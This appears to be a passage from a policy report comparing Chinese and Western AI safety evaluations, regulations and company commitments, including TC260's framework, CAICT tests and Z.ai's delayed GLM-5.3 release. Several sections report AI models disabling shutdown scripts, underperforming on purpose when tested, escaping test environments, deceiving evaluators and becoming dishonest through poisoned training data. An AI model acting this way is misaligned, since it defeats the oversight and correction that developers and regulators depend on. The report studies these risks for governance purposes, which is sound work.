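Chinese researchers have also tested models directly instead of relying on paperwork. In 2025 Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, began publishing quarterly comparisons of models from 15 leading developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards, and that a fifth of models scored below 60. A Chinese evaluator therefore also put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead on safeguards. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

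The order is less clear on other tests. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating model safety, compared 14 models on nine kinds of frontier risk. Overall scores differed by only about 13 percentage points, and no model came first on more than two of the nine. DeepSeek-R1 did best on sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test) but worst on a benchmark of knowledge useful for weapons. Developers' documentation may well vary more than their models' behaviour.

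### Political content in American documents

The values objection fits some American political documents much better than it fits the Index. In April 2026 the chairs of two House committees wrote to Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), described three categories of severe risk from Chinese models, the first being that they manipulate and suppress information.

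A White House memo from the same month also mixed politics with security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that the spread of Chinese systems embeds both Communist Party ideology and security vulnerabilities in other countries.

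A benchmark for catastrophic risk should leave out political censorship. Censorship is a serious matter for people who rely on a model for information, but refusing to criticise the Chinese government does not make a model more likely to help someone attack a power grid. Chinese law also limits what models may say about politics, so a developer might be unable to satisfy both the Chinese government and a Western one that penalises censorship.

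### Who writes the benchmarks

Critics who object to exclusion have a better case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their safety frameworks for themselves. The Future of Life Institute chose the Index's indicators, taking some from SaferAI's list. For context, it gave reviewers the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with the guide to Chinese rules.

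Yi Zeng is the only one of the seven reviewers based in China. The other six work in North America and Britain. Zeng has standing in Chinese AI safety as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and also serves on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. But one reviewer among seven has limited influence over an average. Individual grades are confidential, and not every reviewer grades every domain, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zeng judged the Chinese companies differently. Zeng reviews as an independent expert and does not represent DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

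The institute's survey gave the companies a chance to present their own account. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer it, but neither did the Western companies xAI and Mistral.

Comparing the standard with a list that Chinese specialists wrote could show whether exclusion has distorted it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most developers with safety frameworks monitor two to four of these areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

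*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion

The Chinese list covers everything on the Western one except nuclear and radiological weapons, and it covers in more detail how AI might escape control. When the researchers tested models from mid-2025, none crossed the framework's "yellow line", an early warning level, for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out that most models had crossed it. Western developers reason similarly when a test cannot exclude danger. Chinese participation would probably have changed little about which catastrophes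 the standard covers.

It might have changed how the standard treats open weights, since many of the leading developers' safeguards work only on closed models. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. Several months earlier, the Index had found no published framework at Z.ai. Helping to write the framework does not commit Z.ai to following it, but the company can no longer say that outsiders wrote every standard for the models it releases.

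### Rivalry as an excuse to deregulate

Chinese officials mostly complain about rivalry. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry responded to American agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distillation. Its statement, carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), accused the United States of politicising a normal technical and commercial issue, pursuing "technological hegemony" and trying to keep other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. The ministry also alleged a double standard, because some American companies have disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. It offered talks on the basis of equality and threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry used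 those words to describe the American claims. The commerce ministry did not discuss whether Chinese models have adequate safeguards, so its statement is not evidence on that question.

American critics worry instead that talk of a race with China weakens regulation at home. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, collected examples from 2018 to early 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former defence officials signed a letter opposing antitrust bills on national security grounds, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Meanwhile, China was enforcing its own antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent and expanding its data protection rules, so the picture of an unregulated rival was inaccurate.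 These examples are old, and they concern competition and privacy rather than catastrophic risks.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it. Deregulation would do so only if the country's lead lasted, safety rules really slowed companies down, and racing ahead without them made the country safer.

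Abiri disputes each of these assumptions. On one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, which suggests that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty, though Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Abiri expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later it would help modestly funded groups obtain biological weapons, and eventually it would push rivals to deploy systems that nobody can control. If every government drops safeguards to get ahead, none gains a lasting advantage.

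The claim about short leads is the easiest to challenge. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon could argue that a six-month lead at the right moment would decide the contest, so a safety rule that delayed a country by six months would be a serious disadvantage. Abiri answers that a country gains nothing by being first to deploy a system it cannot control. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely the leader is to lose control, which cannot be determined from performance gaps.

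Abiri's work gives those who grade Chinese developers reason to worry about how a poor grade could be used in their own countries. An American politician could cite DeepSeek's F as proof that safety rules would handicap the more careful side. But if Chinese developers usually catch up within months, Americans have a direct interest in the quality of Chinese safeguards and in a standard that Chinese developers would be willing to meet.

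### The distillation advisory

Two American documents from autumn 2026 show how safety and rivalry mix. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

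In their executive summary, the agencies describe the harm as the loss of proprietary capabilities and a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". They recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. None of these steps involves testing the Chinese models for danger. Even if every accusation is true, the complaint is mainly about unfair competition and broken terms of use.

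Distillation may also affect safety. The White House memo said that it lets foreign actors deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is partly plausible, because a model trained on Claude's answers may acquire some of Claude's abilities but not the filters that Anthropic runs around Claude. The new developer can add its own refusal training and filters, however, so the only way to know whether the copy is less safe is to test it. The agencies' advice could interfere with testing, because a company that mistook a Chinese safety researcher for a distiller might secretly give that researcher altered answers.

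### The House chairs' report

The chairs who wrote to Airbnb spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In November they published a longer report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). According to its subtitle, China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists five findings. Four concern the spread of Chinese models through the American economy, their low price, distillation, and Beijing's wish to make other countries dependent on its technology. The fifth concerns risks that grow as the models become more capable. The foreword begins with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose network equipment Congress later paid to remove under a $5 billion programme.

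But the report contains a serious safety argument. In September, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier. The chairs say anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model with an attack-testing tool developed in China.

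One can see how much of the report depends on safety by imagining that the same models came from an American company. The worry about dependence on Beijing would disappear, but the worry about cyberattacks would be just as strong, because a criminal can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

The chairs' recommendations mostly address dependence. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models. Such a ban might protect an agency from hidden flaws in a model, but it would not stop an attacker who has already downloaded it. An equally capable American open-weight model would create the same danger unless its developer found safeguards that still work after the model is published. One recommendation,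 to evaluate Chinese models systematically, does fit the safety argument.

The report is therefore mostly about rivalry, though it also describes a real safety problem. A government can have good reasons to keep a rival's software out of its power grid, but those reasons come from the relationship between the two countries and cannot show whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. Serious incidents with AI agents in 2026 involved an American developer, so a government that checked only Chinese models would miss part of the danger.

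### When a true finding serves a rival

These concerns don't make a finding inaccurate. Z.ai published no analysis of whether GLM-5 could help someone make a biological weapon, and that is true whether a safety researcher or a hostile congressman points it out. If people had to ignore every finding that a rival could exploit, governments couldn't warn the public about dangerous foreign products.

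The counter-argument is that much of the evidence about safeguards comes from the companies themselves, and they will stop providing it if they expect punishment for what they reveal. The Future of Life Institute considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The American agencies named it in their advisory, and the House Homeland Security Committee devoted a separate annex to its alleged links to a Chinese military cyber force. Z.ai has publicly denied US allegations of military ties. Nothing suggests that its openness about safety caused any of this, but a rival such as DeepSeek could reasonably conclude that openness brings no protection.

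There is little direct evidence that American pressure has made Chinese companies less willing to cooperate. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had already skipped the Index's survey before the September advisory. Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI came out two months after the advisory, so pressure has not ended Z.ai's public work on safety.

Open weights also limit how much a company can hide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can measure its abilities and try to remove its safeguards without permission. They cannot see what the company tested beforehand, which results worried its staff, or how it uses more powerful models internally. Misusing a finding therefore does the most damage to what outsiders can learn about a company's decisions, which is the information a safety framework is meant to provide.

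CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a Chinese company has to assume that anything it tells CAISI may reach the officials who decide on export controls. This is a reason to keep measurement separate from punishment where possible. A test is easier to accept if the tester also applies it to American models, publishes the method and lets a Chinese laboratory repeat it.

### The example release

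The developer in the example release would have little basis for calling a simulated attack on a corporate network a Western test, because it contains no political questions. The developer would have better grounds to dispute the level of success that should stop the release, because Western companies chose the existing thresholds without consulting it.

The developer would probably worry most about how the result is used. If the model does well in the simulated attack, an American official could cite the score in support of the next chip rule. Running no test avoids this, but only until the developer publishes the weights, when American testers can download them and run the attack themselves. The developer would then learn how dangerous its model is too late to withdraw it.

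## China's own rules and safety tests

A Chinese developer must satisfy regulators before it opens a chatbot to the public, even if it runs no attack tests. Those regulators ask a lot about what a model writes but very little about what it could help an attacker do. China's official documents on catastrophic risk are mostly guidance. Any baseline that China accepts will have to be compatible with this system.

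### What the binding rules cover

The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in July 2023 and put into force that August. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this rule, a company whose model could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The company has to show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, is fair in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

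The duty to uphold socialist values is political, and no other country would want it in a shared baseline. The remaining duties look much like consumer protection rules elsewhere. None of them covers whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. It took effect in November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A developer must sample each source of training data and may not use any source with more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content. The developer must then filter all the data it keeps. At least 90 percent of sampled outputs from the finished model must be free of 31 listed types of risk, which span content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.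 The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content. It must answer all others, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

The 90 percent figure applies to the model's own output, before any other system has processed it. This suits open-weight models, because a developer can't reach the figure by adding a filter that people who download the weights wouldn't receive.

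But a pass rate is a poor measure of catastrophic danger. If a tester spread its questions evenly over the 31 types, a model that failed every question on three of them could still pass by giving clean answers on the other 28, or 90.3 percent of the questions. That may be tolerable for misleading adverts, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers, but it would be far too lenient for help with a pathogen, where one useful answer might be enough. The test also samples what a model writes, while the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 measured what a model could do with tools on a network.

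The standard is officially only "recommended", but companies would find it hard to ignore because regulators use it to support the registration and assessment that the Interim Measures require. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, though Z.ai and Moonshot did not. CSET considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

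Other laws add little on dangerous capabilities. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to cover AI risk, but Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China judged that this created no new binding obligations for developers. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, describes an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor in Beijing who heads a university institute for AI governance. According to that interview, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government.

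Zhang, Kodama and colleagues also conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, but they think the existing system could do more. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, the first two being prevention and monitoring. The researchers propose that regulators use those two phases to require tests for catastrophic capabilities and a safety framework from every frontier developer.

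Their definition of an AI catastrophe is also useful for a common minimum standard. It covers events that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is consistent with the most severe level in China's natural disaster plan and with the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Chinese and American officials would disagree about many parts of a common standard, but they already have similar ideas of how large a catastrophe has to be.

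### TC260's framework

The work of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, shows official concern about catastrophe most clearly. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. It has issued a new version every year since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives priority to innovation and development. It also calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks, and one of its five principles is that AI must always remain under human control. Preventing loss of control was already a principle in the 2025 version. The new version describes loss of control in some detail. A model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real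 abilities or refuse instructions.

The committee cites reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could continue a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolated test environments into real systems. An unreleased OpenAI model also broke out in this way and got into Hugging Face's systems. The committee also worries that AI may start to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. Anthropic and OpenAI say they share these concerns, so there is more common ground than the dispute over Western benchmarks suggests.

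Official Chinese statements differ on biological misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework's earlier versions identified the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a risk. According to AI Safety in China, a Chinese white paper on arms control flagged AI combined with dual-use chemicals but no other AI-driven route to weapons of mass destruction. On 10 September 2026 the same newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. None of these statements requires a developer to test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

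The committee has become more specific about open weights. In version 2.0 it warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the technical remedies "unsatisfying", since that version proposed only a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. In version 3.0 the committee recognises that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have difficulty auditing safety rules that one company designs and keeps opaque, an objection that a Western developer would have to answer if it presented closed release as the safe option.

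SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 2.0 refined the categories of risk and introduced principles for grading them. The biggest change in version 3.0 is its attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Version 3.0 adds separate sections on agents and robots, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also covers cyberattacks that an agent begins on its own while pursuing a legitimate task.

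The framework is not binding. In a television interview that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as guidance that regulators can use as a standard for assessing companies, which gives it some practical weight. The interviewer added that it lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. But these prohibitions apply to users, and a criminal who has already downloaded the weights has little reason to obey them.

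This framework reflects rivalry between countries too. The committee's list of supply-chain risks includes "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips and software. A shared baseline would have to leave out both that passage and American complaints about dependence on Beijing.

So far, Beijing has tolerated open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests the government may introduce graded controls. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so tighter Chinese rules would matter well beyond China.

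### CAICT's tests

Some Chinese tests do measure dangerous capability. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with the government, released an evaluation of 15 models in July 2025. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai's GLM family. ChinAI gives the results:

| CAICT's risk class | Models |
|---|---|
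| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT tested how models behave when they write code. Zhang and colleagues report that one concern was how often people without professional training succeeded in getting complete attack code from the models. That is close to the question in the example release, and much more relevant than whether a chatbot avoids illegal content. AI Safety in China, which attributes the work to a major state-affiliated think tank without naming CAICT, reports that most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

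CAICT anonymised most of the detailed results it reported. The British or Indonesian government would learn that two Chinese models were high-risk, but not enough to judge a particular company. Anonymity also spares the companies the public embarrassment of an F from the Future of Life Institute, which may be why they cooperate. But it makes the tests much less useful for international comparison.

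CAICT also mixes kinds of risk that a catastrophic-risk floor would separate. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk. Another result is more clearly relevant to safeguards. A Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to induce harmful answers.

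CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, with certificates for participants and published results. The tests fall into five groups: the safety of AI models, development platforms, applications, AI tools for security work, and infrastructure. One test repeats the work on coding models, while others cover smartphones and the trustworthiness of development platforms. Registration is voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model could choose not to take part.

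CAICT's priorities may differ from TC260's. AI Safety in China describes a think tank, apparently CAICT, whose report acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered the danger unlikely in the near term. ChinAI dates the report to November 2025. Ten months later, TC260 was warning about models that resist shutdown. Any account of "the Chinese position" on loss of control therefore needs to specify the institution and the date.

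### Yellow lines and red lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 as a template for developers to adopt. For each danger, researchers consider where a system operates, where the threat comes from and which capability would make the harm possible. They then set a yellow line, which is an early warning tied to a concrete threat scenario, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

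The lines create three zones. The first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* explains what a developer should do in each:

- **Green:** release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** strengthen the safeguards and control how the model is deployed.
- **Red:** suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced.

A red line here works as a threshold, since a developer may resume once it has reduced the risk. By contrast, the red lines that Western and Chinese scientists have proposed are meant to forbid a behaviour altogether.

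The laboratory tested 18 Chinese and Western models for that first report, and none crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between agents gradually declined in newer models.

In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covers 13 models, eight from Chinese developers and the rest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It includes no DeepSeek model. The researchers updated five of the original seven areas and left out collusion. They also left out biological and chemical risks, even though in 2025 they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for those risks.

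To test cyberattack skills, the researchers first gave models "capture the flag" exercises, which require getting into a server and finding a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and moderately difficult exercises quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. The researchers also added 17 scenarios to their test of complete attacks, which now has 32 environments.

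More surprisingly, the work on deception found that contaminating only 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data could make the model dishonest in unrelated areas. This is a practical concern for developers that train on large amounts of text from other models or from users.

Some of the laboratory's remedies worked much better than others. One form of training cut opinion shifts from manipulative dialogue by up to 62 percent without reducing general ability. Simple safety reminders gave only superficial protection to agents that learn unsafe behavior from their own memory and tools.

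The report was soon out of date. Its testing ended on 31 January, and by July Kimi K3 had completed the simulated attack on a corporate network once, a task that requires the kind of long planning earlier models had failed at. On 12 August AI Safety in China announced a similar change in Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor, with risk indices up severalfold and multiple models past a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform three weeks earlier, so part of the rise may come from a change in measurement. But GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced two days after the update, suggests that much of the rise was real.

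### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections first. Z.ai missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August.

The model card, a document that accompanies the weights, has a section on "Emergent Cyber Capability" with these scores from Z.ai:

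| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected. The gains were largest in the later stages of an attack, where a model turns a flaw into something an attacker can use. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat an American model on CyberGym. Cornelißen identifies the American model as Fable 5, while *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) identifies it as Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was still behind the best closed models at exploiting the flaws it found.

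Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security specialists including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab helped Z.ai test the model. The trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium- or high-risk. These results show that the model is useful to defenders and give some idea of what attackers could do with it.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reprints a comment from a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. That makes the GLM-5.3 delay an important precedent. No binding Chinese rule required Z.ai to take this precaution, and it acted much as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview.

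The safeguards are less impressive. Z.ai added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training stays with a downloaded copy. According to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation. The model's licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others, so an attacker running it on a rented server would not face one.

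The two weeks may have given defenders time to fix some of the flaws the trials found. But if the American House chairs are right about how cheaply anyone can remove the refusals, the extra time did not make them durable. OpenAI also released Astra within weeks of its first warning, but kept control of the weights.

### Weaker safeguards or fewer publications

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies do more safety work than they publish. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability without disclosing the results. Companies make regulatory filings that foreigners cannot read, and CAICT withholds most names. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release, so at least some unpublished assessments probably exist, and a lack of published results does not show that a company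 ran no tests.

Secrecy cannot explain results from testing the models directly, though. CAICT put 11 of the 15 models it tested in the medium or high class. Concordia AI's earlier monitoring ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ahead on safeguards. Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its protections. CAICT and Concordia AI are Chinese institutions with no obvious reason to favor American companies.

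CAICT compared Chinese models only with one another, and its tests are well over a year old. DeepSight found much smaller differences between models than the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest. Still, the evidence suggests that the leading Western developers have stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Much of their advantage probably comes from controls around closed models, so it would be smaller if the comparison covered only protections built into the model weights.

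There is too little evidence about decisions inside companies to say that Chinese practice is weaker. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether it has ever delayed a model because of a bad test result. The evidence on biological misuse is just as uncertain, because no Chinese rule requires companies to test for it and the latest Shanghai report did not update its results. A baseline that required developers to publish a short account of their tests would do more to resolve this disagreement than grading them again.

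### The example release under Chinese rules

The developer in the example release would probably have to register its model and pass a content assessment if it also ran a public chatbot. It is less clear whether these requirements would apply if it only uploaded the weights, because the national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through interactive or programmable interfaces, and a file of weights is not such an interface. In either case, no binding Chinese rule would require the developer to run a simulated cyberattack before publishing the model.

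The 90 percent pass rate would not stop the release, because a model can refuse most harmful questions and still be able to attack a network once someone removes its refusal training. The Shanghai framework would be stricter if the developer chose to follow it. It requires controlled deployment for a model in the yellow zone, which is hard to achieve if anyone can download the model. The developer would have to keep the model on its own servers or show that stronger safeguards had brought it back into the green zone.

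CAICT could check the model only if the developer registered it. Even then, a foreign government might never learn which model received which result. Z.ai's use of universities and security companies as testers is a better precedent, as long as the testers can publish what they find.

One advantage of Chinese rules over leading Western practice is that the developer could hardly dismiss them as foreign. Its own government made them, and several Chinese developers helped write the technical standard. Adding a cyberattack test to the assessment that companies already complete would be a smaller step than asking them to adopt Anthropic's policy. China has no binding rules on dangerous capabilities, so until regulators add that test, the developer could copy Z.ai's two-week delay and publish the weights without breaking any.

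## The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Some Chinese developers have promised more than Chinese law requires. Z.ai did so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two other Chinese companies joined in February 2025. Between those dates, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic text that addresses some of the same topics. Any international baseline for severe risks that Chinese and Western developers already share is in these promises.

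### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung. Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. In February 2025, Nvidia, the startup Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also signed (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

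The commitments concern severe risks and follow the same steps as a safety framework. Their wording appears in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. A signatory assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights, and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

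Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. After that, it has to report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It shares more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Z.ai would therefore share them with the Chinese government and Anthropic with the US government. Neither company has to show anything to the other's government, so a rival state can verify very little this way.

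The signatories did not agree on particular tests, a list of dangers to test for, or a common limit on risk. Each company decides which risks are severe and when they become intolerable, although it may take advice from its government. It does not have to admit outside testers, but it does have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

The wording also gives companies ways to avoid the commitments. They apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer that trails the best American models by four to eight months could say that its model does not qualify, though a company that signed as a frontier developer would look foolish arguing this. The introduction creates a bigger problem by allowing the companies' "approaches", described in the eight numbered paragraphs, to evolve as long as the companies publicly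 explain the change. The promise to stop is in one of those paragraphs, so a company could drop it, publish its reasons and claim that it was still complying.

### The Chinese commitments, clause by clause

In December 2024 CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that tests Chinese models, issued the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are on both this list and the Seoul one, while Moonshot is on neither.

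| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models, severe risks | AI in general |
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-teaming before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk that would be intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Nothing |
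| Security | Controls on unreleased weights, protection against insiders | Encrypted data, tests for weaknesses in infrastructure, plans for security incidents |
| Openness | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures and of a model's abilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
| Outside checks | An explanation of how outsiders take part, if they do | General oversight by "all stakeholders" |
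| Open models | Nothing | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Training data | Nothing | Detection of poisoned data |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and enough resources | A named leader and a specialised safety team |

The Chinese text's main omission is a point at which a company must stop. A "baseline" might work as a threshold if a company wrote it that way, but the signatories did not promise to tie it to severe harm or to hold back a model that fails to meet it. Singer suggests an economic reason for this difference. The Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked too restrictive.

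The testing clause also differs in what it covers. For large models, Chinese signatories prioritize testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, areas where a customer might rely on a bad answer. The text does not mention weapons or cyberattacks by the model, and its security clauses are about protecting the company's own systems.

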